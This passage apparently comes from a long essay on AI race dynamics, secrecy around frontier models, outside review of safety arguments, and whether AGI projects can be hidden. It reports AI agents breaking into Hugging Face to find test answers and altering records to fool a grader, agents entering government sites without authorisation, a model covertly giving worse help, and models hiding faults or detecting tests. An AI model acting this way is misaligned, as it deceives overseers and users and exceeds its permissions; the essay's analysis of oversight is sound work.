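A larger lead is not always safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analysed when states use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is weak, that state does not use the unsafe technology unless it catches up. But if the rivals are bitter enemies and the lagging state is fairly capable, the shared risk can fall when it catches up. This is the reverse of Bostrom's worry, but it applies only to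 intense rivalries. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing some of its discoveries with a rival that agrees to stay out of one dangerous technology. If the prize for coming first is very large, this works only for some sizes of lead.

### Imagined rivals and determined ones

Secrecy can start a race by leading one side to overestimate the other. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had over a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race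 by credibly sharing its real capabilities. Einstein likewise said later that he would have done nothing towards the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

Their other cases show secrecy preventing a race. Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority, and changed his mind only when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and showed how close the two countries were in capability. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990. Because nobody knew how far it had got, its rivals did not respond by building their own.

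These cases fit the theory well, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. They also show that a government or company deciding what to publish has to know whether its rivals underestimate or overestimate its lead, which is hard to judge when the rivals are secretive too.

Others reply that secrecy makes little difference because rivals will race anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to fear that announcing AGI milestones would speed up rivals, but now expects them to go almost as fast as they can either way. Investors and people in the industry often know roughly what the leading companies can do, and foreign governments may learn it through spies. If so, a company that hides its progress may be hiding it only from the public and honest officials.

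This is a good reply to the fear that news of progress will make rivals try harder, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's argument that rivals with the leader's algorithms can achieve more with the same effort. Even news of capabilities can help rivals in this way, as OpenAI's preview of o1 helped DeepSeek, and it can also help them raise money. The reply is therefore strongest when developers share general information about capabilities and weakest when they share code.

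### Whether leaders pause

Until 2026 there was little direct evidence of what a leading AI developer would do if it thought its safety work had fallen behind. In July of that year, OpenAI tested an unreleased model's hacking skills. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the company's AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to look for some of the test's answers. They then altered the record of their actions to trick the automated grader.

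In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. OpenAI used the pause to tighten the security of its research systems and monitor its models more closely. Meta was speeding up at the time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

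OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but stopped training its most advanced models again later that month. It had disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, the company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

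Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had already held back its Mythos model from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

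Close competition has therefore not ruled out pausing, contrary to a strong version of Bostrom's argument. But OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about two weeks each and didn't cover all its work. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up half its lead, and the six months of control work in Bostrom's example would take twice as long as the lead. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The companies behaved roughly as one would expect from the racing model, taking the precautions that a short lead allowed.

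It is also hard to tell how much they gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. It also released new models in September and November, so the delay had not yet cost it any sales. The article still argues that Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei acknowledged this would make up for some of the lost time.

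### Slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that the whole industry should slow down. He gave two reasons: progress had been much faster since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and a more capable group of agents could do enormous damage if it behaved like those that attacked Hugging Face. He thought every leading company should act as though the incident had happened to it.

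His second reason involves an effect missing from the racing models, which assume that teams learn only about each other's capabilities and already know how dangerous it is to cut safety. Real developers don't know this, and a rival's accident can show them they have underestimated the danger. If OpenAI had kept its agents' behaviour secret, Amodei would have had a weaker case for slowing down. Publishing accidents may therefore make a race safer even when publishing progress makes it more dangerous.

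Amodei also explained why he wanted extra time now but had seen little use for it in 2023. The models then were too weak to act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Bostrom's example is realistic in one important respect, because developers can do some of the most valuable safety work only at a late stage, when they have the most to lose by stopping.

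Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let independent evaluators work inside the companies to confirm it. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and a limit on the speed of progress, followed by an agreement with authoritarian governments if possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

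American companies could delay for much longer by agreement than any one of them could alone. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind American ones, so a joint pause could allow six months of control work without letting China get ahead, though perhaps only barely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates and that fear of China is not a strong objection to a pause.

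Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's September proposal. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* reports that Altman had told OpenAI's staff just before it appeared that he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not coordinate. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The White House has since endorsed steps similar to the independent evaluators Amodei proposed and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures could build some trust, but they don't slow AI development.

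The American Conservative objects that such an agreement would create a cartel, because only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules. This is a real drawback, because having fewer independent competitors makes a race less dangerous but also leaves more power with those that remain.

Musk, who runs xAI, doubted that research itself would slow down but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of the newest models, but it would do little about accidents like the one in July, which happened during a company's own tests. The companies' private models would also keep improving, and outsiders would know less and less about them.

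## What goes wrong when few people oversee a secret project

A company that keeps its strongest models to itself still has to decide whether they are safe to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a few people making this decision in secret would probably get it wrong. He explained why in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he leads.

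### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive job. He thought there was a good chance that somebody would train one before the end of the decade, and expected the developer to hide it for at least some months. He guessed that companies were already waiting three to nine months between developing a new capability and announcing it. He expected the wait to grow, because an AGI's owners would fear a public backlash, harder competition and attempts to shut them down. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. An AGI would also make secrecy easier, since it could do much of the company's research and fewer employees would have to know about it. Kokotajlo allows that an AGI would be harder to hide if it had to learn from millions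 of customers.

In a secret project, a few dozen employees would have to make the AGI trustworthy and find out whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and choose which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the project's leaders, even those with bad motives, to tell the president early. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one who already knew would think the whistleblower was a traitor. The president would probably lack the expertise to judge the system's safety, and would hesitate to consult many experts because any of them might leak.

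One of Kokotajlo's examples shows how hard the decisions could be. Researchers propose a redesign that would let them monitor the AGI's high-level thoughts. The redesign would take a lot of time and money, the new system would be less powerful, and the method might not work. The existing system seems to be behaving well. An executive with rivals a few months behind has obvious reasons to refuse, and nobody outside the project would know that the researchers had asked.

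The existing system might be behaving well only to avoid being retrained. Kokotajlo distinguishes ordinary faults from those that lead a system to stop people noticing and fixing them. Engineers can correct an ordinary fault when they find it, but a single concealed fault could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its overseers and has access to the company's computers. He expects hurried, largely automated research to produce at least a few concealed faults, so he thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI with the wrong goals, run by a small group of people who trust it.

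If the group does succeed, its members will control a superhuman AI that does what they want. They could use it to take over the American government. They might also abuse it in less dramatic ways. For instance, leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear being put on trial if they gave up power, and ask the AI how to avoid that.

The danger of a takeover follows fairly directly from secrecy, since people can't resist one they don't know about. The danger of a concealed failure also depends on whether outsiders would have caught what the insiders missed.

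Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He thought openness would cause an intense race, and that the winner would neglect safety or use AGI to seize power. The best protection seemed to be for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn about an American project even if the American public doesn't. He also thinks the situation will be chaotic enough to tempt even good people to abuse their power. He had treated openness as a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, but he now wants outsiders to know what the systems can do and to study them without getting the weights. He says he isn't confident about any of this.

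### Whether the first bomb would ignite the air

Kokotajlo compares the decisions facing a secret AGI project with one that physicists made during the Second World War. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy released might fuse more of them, until the whole atmosphere was on fire. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

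Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theory team, then found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Teller and two colleagues later worked through the problem in detail and found that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Where they were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous possibility. Their report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, is dated 1946, a year after the first test. It still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

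Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, passed on a more alarming account. In it, Enrico Fermi put the risk as high as 10 per cent, and nobody showed that ignition was impossible until after the test. But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that the team immediately did further calculations, which convinced Teller. The physicists probably settled the matter among themselves before the test and wrote it up properly afterwards.

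The scientists were right, so an outside reviewer would probably have agreed with them. But Ord points out that they checked their work in poor conditions. Wartime secrecy prevented the outside review that an ordinary academic paper would have had. The scientists also wanted the bomb to be possible, since their country needed it. Ord doubts that a handful of people from one nation should have decided for everyone else whether the checks were good enough.

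Twelve years later, American bomb scientists got a similar calculation badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the team at Los Alamos expected an explosion of about five megatons and got fifteen. They had assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would contribute no energy, but it contributed more than the form of lithium they were counting on. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Ord notes that the scientists had spent much longer on this calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and knew more about the physics by then.

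Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for how much such mistakes matter. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report estimates only the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. Suppose this is one in a billion. If the reasoning has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

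A second team can reduce this part of the risk. If it would catch nine such flaws in ten, the total falls to about one in ten million. But the team has to analyse the problem afresh. Rechecking the arithmetic for Castle Bravo would not have revealed the error, which was a wrong assumption about lithium. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have asked one group to make the best possible case against going ahead, and a separate group to analyse the danger from scratch. The value of outside review in 1942 would have come mainly from the reviewers' independence, so both groups could have worked in secret.

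### Whether more reviewers find more errors

Kokotajlo wants far more people involved, and expects openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the study of an AGI and its developer's safety arguments. Like Hibbard in 2008, he hopes that a larger group will find problems that a small one missed. Programmers know this idea as Linus's law, Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

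If a safety argument has a flaw and each of 30 insiders has an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent. If 3,000 outsiders also look, each with only a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 95 per cent. By the same calculation, it is dangerous for many people to hold an unsafe AGI, but large numbers help here because one person who finds a flaw can tell everyone else.

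But if only 30 of those outsiders look, their chance of finding the flaw drops to 3 per cent. And adding more people won't help much if everybody relies on the same faulty test.

Open-source software shows both the benefits and the limits of having many reviewers. *Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that different users find different bugs, and cites evidence that developers release patches for open-source programs almost twice as fast as for closed ones. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), by a contributor to the Linux operating system, describes how he posted an early version of a change and strangers reviewed it so many times that he isn't sure he ever got to test it. But he warns other programmers to ask how many people will look at their code, and how many of them will be good enough to find the bugs. Many people don't test a new version until others have finished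 with it.

Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) describes research in which files changed by nine or more developers were sixteen times as likely to contain a security flaw as files changed by fewer. This doesn't refute Linus's law, because these developers were writing code as well as reading it, and every new author can add a mistake. Complicated files probably also attract more developers and have more flaws. Other researchers counted reviewers and found that files with more of them were also more likely to have flaws, even after accounting for file size. However, files were less likely to have flaws if their reviewers had experience fixing security problems.

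The number of reviewers therefore seems to matter less than their skill and what they are looking for. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) makes this point in defence of closed software, in which the company had an obvious interest. On this view, both open and closed software can be secure if qualified people inspect it for security problems. But a closed company's customers have to take its word that such an inspection took place.

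A mistake can remain for years if people have access to the code but don't examine it closely. Ord and his colleagues mention a widely used standard search routine in the programming language Java that contained a bug for nine years. The bug appeared only when somebody searched a very large list. Developers of an AGI could face a similar problem if it behaved well in every ordinary situation and badly in one that nobody had yet tried.

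Their best example for Kokotajlo's purposes is a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Before it opened, physicists considered whether its collisions might create a form of matter that would swallow the Earth. They argued that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout history, and the Moon and stars were still there. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. If such collisions did destroy planets, nobody on those planets would be left to notice, so survivors would see a reassuring history whether the risk was high or low. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found that the risk was still tiny.

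Another outsider, Adrian Kent, found a different mistake. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how he showed that one paper's safety standard would have allowed an accelerator likely to destroy the Earth within five years. Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom could find these errors because the physicists had published their arguments. But if the accelerator had been dangerous, Tegmark and Bostrom's correction would have come far too late. An AGI's developers would similarly have to give outsiders access, and enough time to look for mistakes, before relying on the system.

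### Studying a model instead of reading its code

People wrote the software in these examples line by line. An author who wants an ordinary program to serve its owner at everyone else's expense has to write instructions for that, and a reviewer may find them. A language model's code mostly describes how to carry out the model's arithmetic and adjust its weights in training. The same code can produce an honest or a deceitful model, depending on the training data and what the developers reward. Reading the code could reveal a bad training method, but not what a particular model had learned.

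Kokotajlo compares AI developers with SpaceX, which understands its rockets very well and can simulate each flight using familiar laws of physics. Its rockets have still blown up, and its engineers have fixed the problem and tried again. He says that nobody has comparable laws for predicting which goals a neural network will acquire in training, and that nobody can reliably measure those goals afterwards.

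No method exists for checking a model's goals. This makes the insiders' mistakes more likely, but it also weakens the case for a crowd of reviewers, who couldn't check the goals either. Thousands of outsiders could, however, try many more ways of inventing a method. They are therefore likely to help more with an AGI by doing research than by reviewing it, and for that they need to be able to experiment on the model.

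To study a model, researchers need to do more than chat with it. A commenter on the July 2026 post *Model access for third-parties* lists some of the things this requires. Researchers have to train the model further to see how its behaviour changes, and look at what happens inside it while it works. It also helps if they can write the beginning of its answer and see how it continues. Anyone with the weights can do all of this, but customers of a closed model often can't.

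Outsiders have already questioned how developers test their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, broadly agreed with the developers that their assessments of whether models have the intended goals were reliable, though it was less certain. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has since argued that these assessments are less reliable than the developers' reports suggest, partly because models can probably detect when they are being tested. The second group of outsiders was useful here because it didn't simply accept the first group's judgement.

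### The case for a small team

The story about the atmosphere also supports the case for trusting a few experts. Bethe said he never believed in the danger, and it took someone with his knowledge of nuclear physics to find Teller's mistake. The public did much worse. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had been willing to go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Bethe said there had never been any such chance and that Buck, who had no scientific training, had misunderstood Compton. The calculations were still secret then, but they had been declassified for two years when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, and Bethe had to write in to call it nonsense.

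Mistaken outsiders can be useful if experts have to answer them, though expert review is clearly better than a newspaper scare. When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole, physicists had mostly assumed that any such hole would evaporate at once. Two physicists, Giddings and Mangano, then wrote a much fuller analysis in 2008. They argued that several theories predict evaporation, and that a black hole that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown the danger. Even if both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and his colleagues praise this approach because if one argument fails, the others may still hold.

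A secret project could hire its own critics and get some of this benefit without the scares. Evidence from software suggests that a few experienced reviewers might do better than many casual ones. But in Kokotajlo's scenario, the people who want to go ahead also choose the reviewers and decide whether to act on their warnings. The Los Alamos team had plenty of skill in 1954 but lacked somebody who would doubt its assumptions about lithium, and a leader in a hurry is unlikely to look for such a person.

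Publicity could also help the wrong people, a concern several readers raised in the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. One argued that publishing internal test results and opening models to researchers would show rivals which ideas were working and help them raise money. Rivals could also train their own models on the opened models' answers. If careful companies guard their secrets better than reckless ones, a rule that forced everyone to share might mostly help the reckless. The same commenter gave a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would make companies spend less effectively on safety, because they might concentrate on bad press, lawsuits and jobs.

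A defender of the essay replied that people in the industry mostly know already, while everyone else can dismiss the news as hype until a credible source confirms it. He also thought the danger of misuse would be small if developers gave access to about 10,000 researchers and monitored them. The critic accepted that monitoring could work well, especially if people audited a sample of their work. Monitored access is a reasonable answer to misuse but a weaker one to competition, because a company can more easily stop a researcher from asking for help with a virus than from remembering what he learned.

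Another commenter doubted that publicity would spread power. He argued that whoever decides a superintelligence's goals will hold the power, and that if the developers tell the world, the president will take the decision away from them. He saw no existing process that could faithfully combine the wishes of all humanity, so he expected a small group to decide either way.

Kokotajlo concedes part of this, since he expects the same few people to make the decisions even if they adopt his proposals. He hopes to change who can take part in the argument beforehand, and how easily the group could use the AGI against everyone else. Congress can't withhold money from a project it has never heard of, and employees elsewhere can't refuse to cooperate with it. Telling them doesn't guarantee that they will act, or act wisely, but if they don't know, only people inside the project can restrain it.

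### Shutting out independent safety research

Secrecy affects safety research even when nobody intends to misuse the AI. *Model access for third-parties* warns of a growing gap between the models that employees of the leading companies can use and those that outside safety researchers can use. In late June 2026, the public could not buy access to the strongest internal models. The post predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind internal ones.

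The delay matters more if AI is speeding up research, because safety researchers use AI in their work as well as studying it. In an AI Futures Project forecast cited in the post, the best internal model at one point makes software research 84 times as fast, while a model three months older makes it nine times as fast. Outsiders with the older model would work at about a ninth of the insiders' speed. According to the post, this overstates the gap, because outsiders will spend much of their time on problems where AI helps less than it does with software.

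Restrictions on released models can get in the way too. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page report on the model's abilities and safety. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to an easily missed passage, which said that Anthropic had limited the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models to avoid speeding up people who were willing to break its rules. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, a separate program looked for requests for help with this work, and the model then gave worse help without telling the user.

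For a researcher, a secretly worse answer may be more harmful than a refusal, because he can't tell whether his idea or the model has failed. One commenter on *Model access for third parties* got refusals while working on small experimental models. He stopped using Fable for such work because he worried that it might also be sabotaging the answers it did give. Another had no trouble over about two million tokens of work on small models (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). These accounts show how an attempt to slow down careless developers can also hinder people trying to make AI safer, but they are anecdotal, so it is hard to say how much research the restrictions prevented.

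Specialist evaluators sometimes get better access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards for testing before release. But Apollo, another evaluator, had no access to a version of Fable without its restrictions on AI research. A METR employee thought METR would usually report a lack of access in its published evaluation, and complain privately if the model was still unannounced. Some commenters thought evaluators should be free to complain in public at once. Others feared that a company would be less generous if every favour to one group brought requests from ten more. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access is less independent than Ord's second team should be.

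Researchers without access to a secret model can still use open-weight models, which are only some months behind. These are often good enough for developing general methods, such as ways to find out what a model has learned. They are much less useful for deciding whether a particular unreleased system is safe, because that system may have learned something no earlier model did.

The gap may eventually shut out many of the companies' own safety staff. One commenter on the July post advised people who had joined a leading developer to work on safety not to count on having the best model when the work mattered most. By then, the commenter reasoned, their employer might have fallen behind, or it might have moved the model into a secret group that excluded them.

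## Whether an AGI project can be kept secret

A developer can hide its best model from most of its own staff, but hiding it from everyone else is harder. How much harder depends on who is looking and on whether the developer wants to conceal the project's existence, methods, weights or capabilities. A company might hide its progress from rivals, or from its own government for fear of being taken over, while those running a government project worry mainly about foreign spies.

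The leading American developers do not hide their existence, but they try to keep their model weights secret and their methods hidden from competitors. They also withhold new capabilities from the public for a while, sometimes after showing them to invited testers.

People who worried about secret projects in 2008 usually imagined a small team with one great insight. Novamente had eight people in 2002 and kept its design in an unpublished manuscript, so it could have become secret without outsiders noticing. A project that needs huge computing power is harder to hide, as Hibbard argued in 2016. Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Hibbard also expected an early AI to reveal itself by interacting with the world to gain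 knowledge, but a language model can learn a great deal from existing text.

### Signs that reveal a project

Electricity use shows where a group of computers is and roughly how big it is, but not what the computers are doing. A data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to train a secret model. Cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, steady power, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official count of 137 in the United States. An established developer can also run a secret project in a publicly known data centre instead of a hidden one.

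Chip purchases show who *could* train a large model. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Buyers can also avoid notice by using smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, so many smuggled chips can be traced, though often only later.

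Someone who knew exactly which chips a developer owned could still misjudge its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who makes such estimates, had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power, but he halved his guess in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He also pointed out that Kaplan had said only "most", so the strongest models may have used more.

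These errors matter because they all lead people to overestimate the computing power a frontier model needs, and so to overlook projects big enough to build one. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run. But he calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it for experiments and for producing training data. A whole project therefore uses more computing power than its final training run, which makes it easier to spot.

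Hiring reveals a developer's ambition, and sometimes a line of research, but little about its progress. Hiring may also become a less useful sign of a secret project. A developer whose AIs do most of the research could move its junior staff to other teams, which would look less suspicious than a wave of departures. It could also monitor everything its AI workers did and erase their memories, and they wouldn't discuss the project with friends outside work. The few people left on the project would know more than any ordinary employee knows today, so a leak from one of them would be more serious.

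Leaks can reveal methods and capabilities, which satellites can't. Leaked figures that SemiAnalysis examined suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Ideas also spread through spies, blog posts and talk at San Francisco house parties, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. This suggests that American developers lose about half their potential lead to followers, though not only through leaks, because following also includes training on the answers of American models and copying methods that others have already shown to work.

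Outsiders may not believe a leak. If an employee announced that his company's AI was massively speeding up research, the claim would sound like the company's advertising. He would probably need internal documents, or some of the model's work, to convince anybody.

Published results, like released products, show only the minimum a developer can do. People can also overlook them. DeepSeek was publicly known and published its methods, yet its progress surprised many American security officials and researchers (The Washington Times, 2025).

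### The Manhattan Project

Kokotajlo says that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from Stalin, who knew more about the project than Congress did. Historians' accounts support him, with some qualifications.

The Manhattan Project's leaders briefed the congressional leaders of both parties in 1944 because they needed help getting the money approved without a debate, according to Vincent Jones's official history, *Manhattan: The Army and the Atomic Bomb* (1985). Almost all other members voted for the spending without knowing what it was for. Senator Harry Truman, who ran an inquiry into waste in war production, came across one of the plants in 1943, and the secretary of war asked him to leave it alone. He did, and learned the full story only when he became president in April 1945.

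Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, independently passed information about the atomic bomb to Soviet intelligence. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that America had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed little surprise. The Soviet Union had also noticed the secrecy itself. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway tells how the physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals in 1942 and found that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. An AI developer's silence would reveal less today, because most of its competitors have also stopped publishing their best methods.

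The Manhattan Project kept the bomb secret from Germany, the enemy it was meant to defeat. German physicists in British custody at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima. The project also hid its purpose better than its existence. More than 100,000 people worked for it at its peak, and most didn't know what they were making. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper published an article about a mysterious town in New Mexico run by Oppenheimer, but it could only repeat rumours about the work there.

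An AGI project could copy some of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. The people who maintain a data centre don't need to know which model is running on the chips, just as workers at Oak Ridge could watch dials without knowing they were separating uranium. A president could also discourage an inquiry, as the secretary of war did. Hiding the buildings would be harder, since private companies now sell satellite photographs and American newspapers are no longer under wartime censorship.

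A very large national project could not go unnoticed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), one of several serious discussions of the idea, reports that an official commission on relations with China has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that such a project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents. These would need about 35 gigawatts, based on the power use that Scher and Thiergart give for the H100, though newer chips would need less.

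The analogy is weakest when it comes to theft. Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviet Union a great deal of help, but it still had to find uranium and build reactors, and it didn't test a bomb until 1949. A spy who copied a model's weights would be taking the finished product, which his government could run as soon as it had enough chips. Espionage is therefore a bigger problem for an AI developer than satellite surveillance.

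### How long capabilities stay hidden

In 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that companies wait three to nine months before announcing a new capability, but he gave no measurements to support this. Developers have since released some figures that allow a rough check, mostly for unreleased models they disclosed in November and December 2026.

Kaplan's article includes scores for three internal Claude models on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to 机器之心, the September model scored 181.8, the November model scored 186.3, and Fable 5.2, the best model available to the public, scored 179.4. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and in early December the public still had nothing as good as Anthropic's September model.

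The same scores also show how far the newest internal model was ahead of the public ones. Fable 5 had scored 169.9 in June, and the public models gained 9.5 points in about five months, or 1.9 points a month. The internal model, from November, scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, a lead of between three and four months at that rate. Anthropic held back its earlier Mythos model for a similar period, from February to June.

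These figures are towards the lower end of Kokotajlo's range, but they measure the wait for *release*, and some models were announced much sooner. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on 22 November about a model from the same month, and Kaplan responded with similar data less than two weeks later. So far Kokotajlo seems to have been wrong to expect longer waits for announcements, though outsiders know only about the models that companies have chosen to mention.

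An announcement can also leave out the important part. Pachocki published *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, but not what it learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's o1 was one of the biggest advances of 2024, but somebody who saw only its loss would have missed this, because GPT-4o's was almost identical. On Anthropic's index, o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o only 127.

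A gap of a few months may also hide more than it used to. In 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusually deep access to the company. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with estimates ranging from 1.3 to three times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included the internal models.

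The public could read METR's conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers. That is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to disclose the removals, but other experts couldn't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions.

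### Whether a state could hide a project from inspectors

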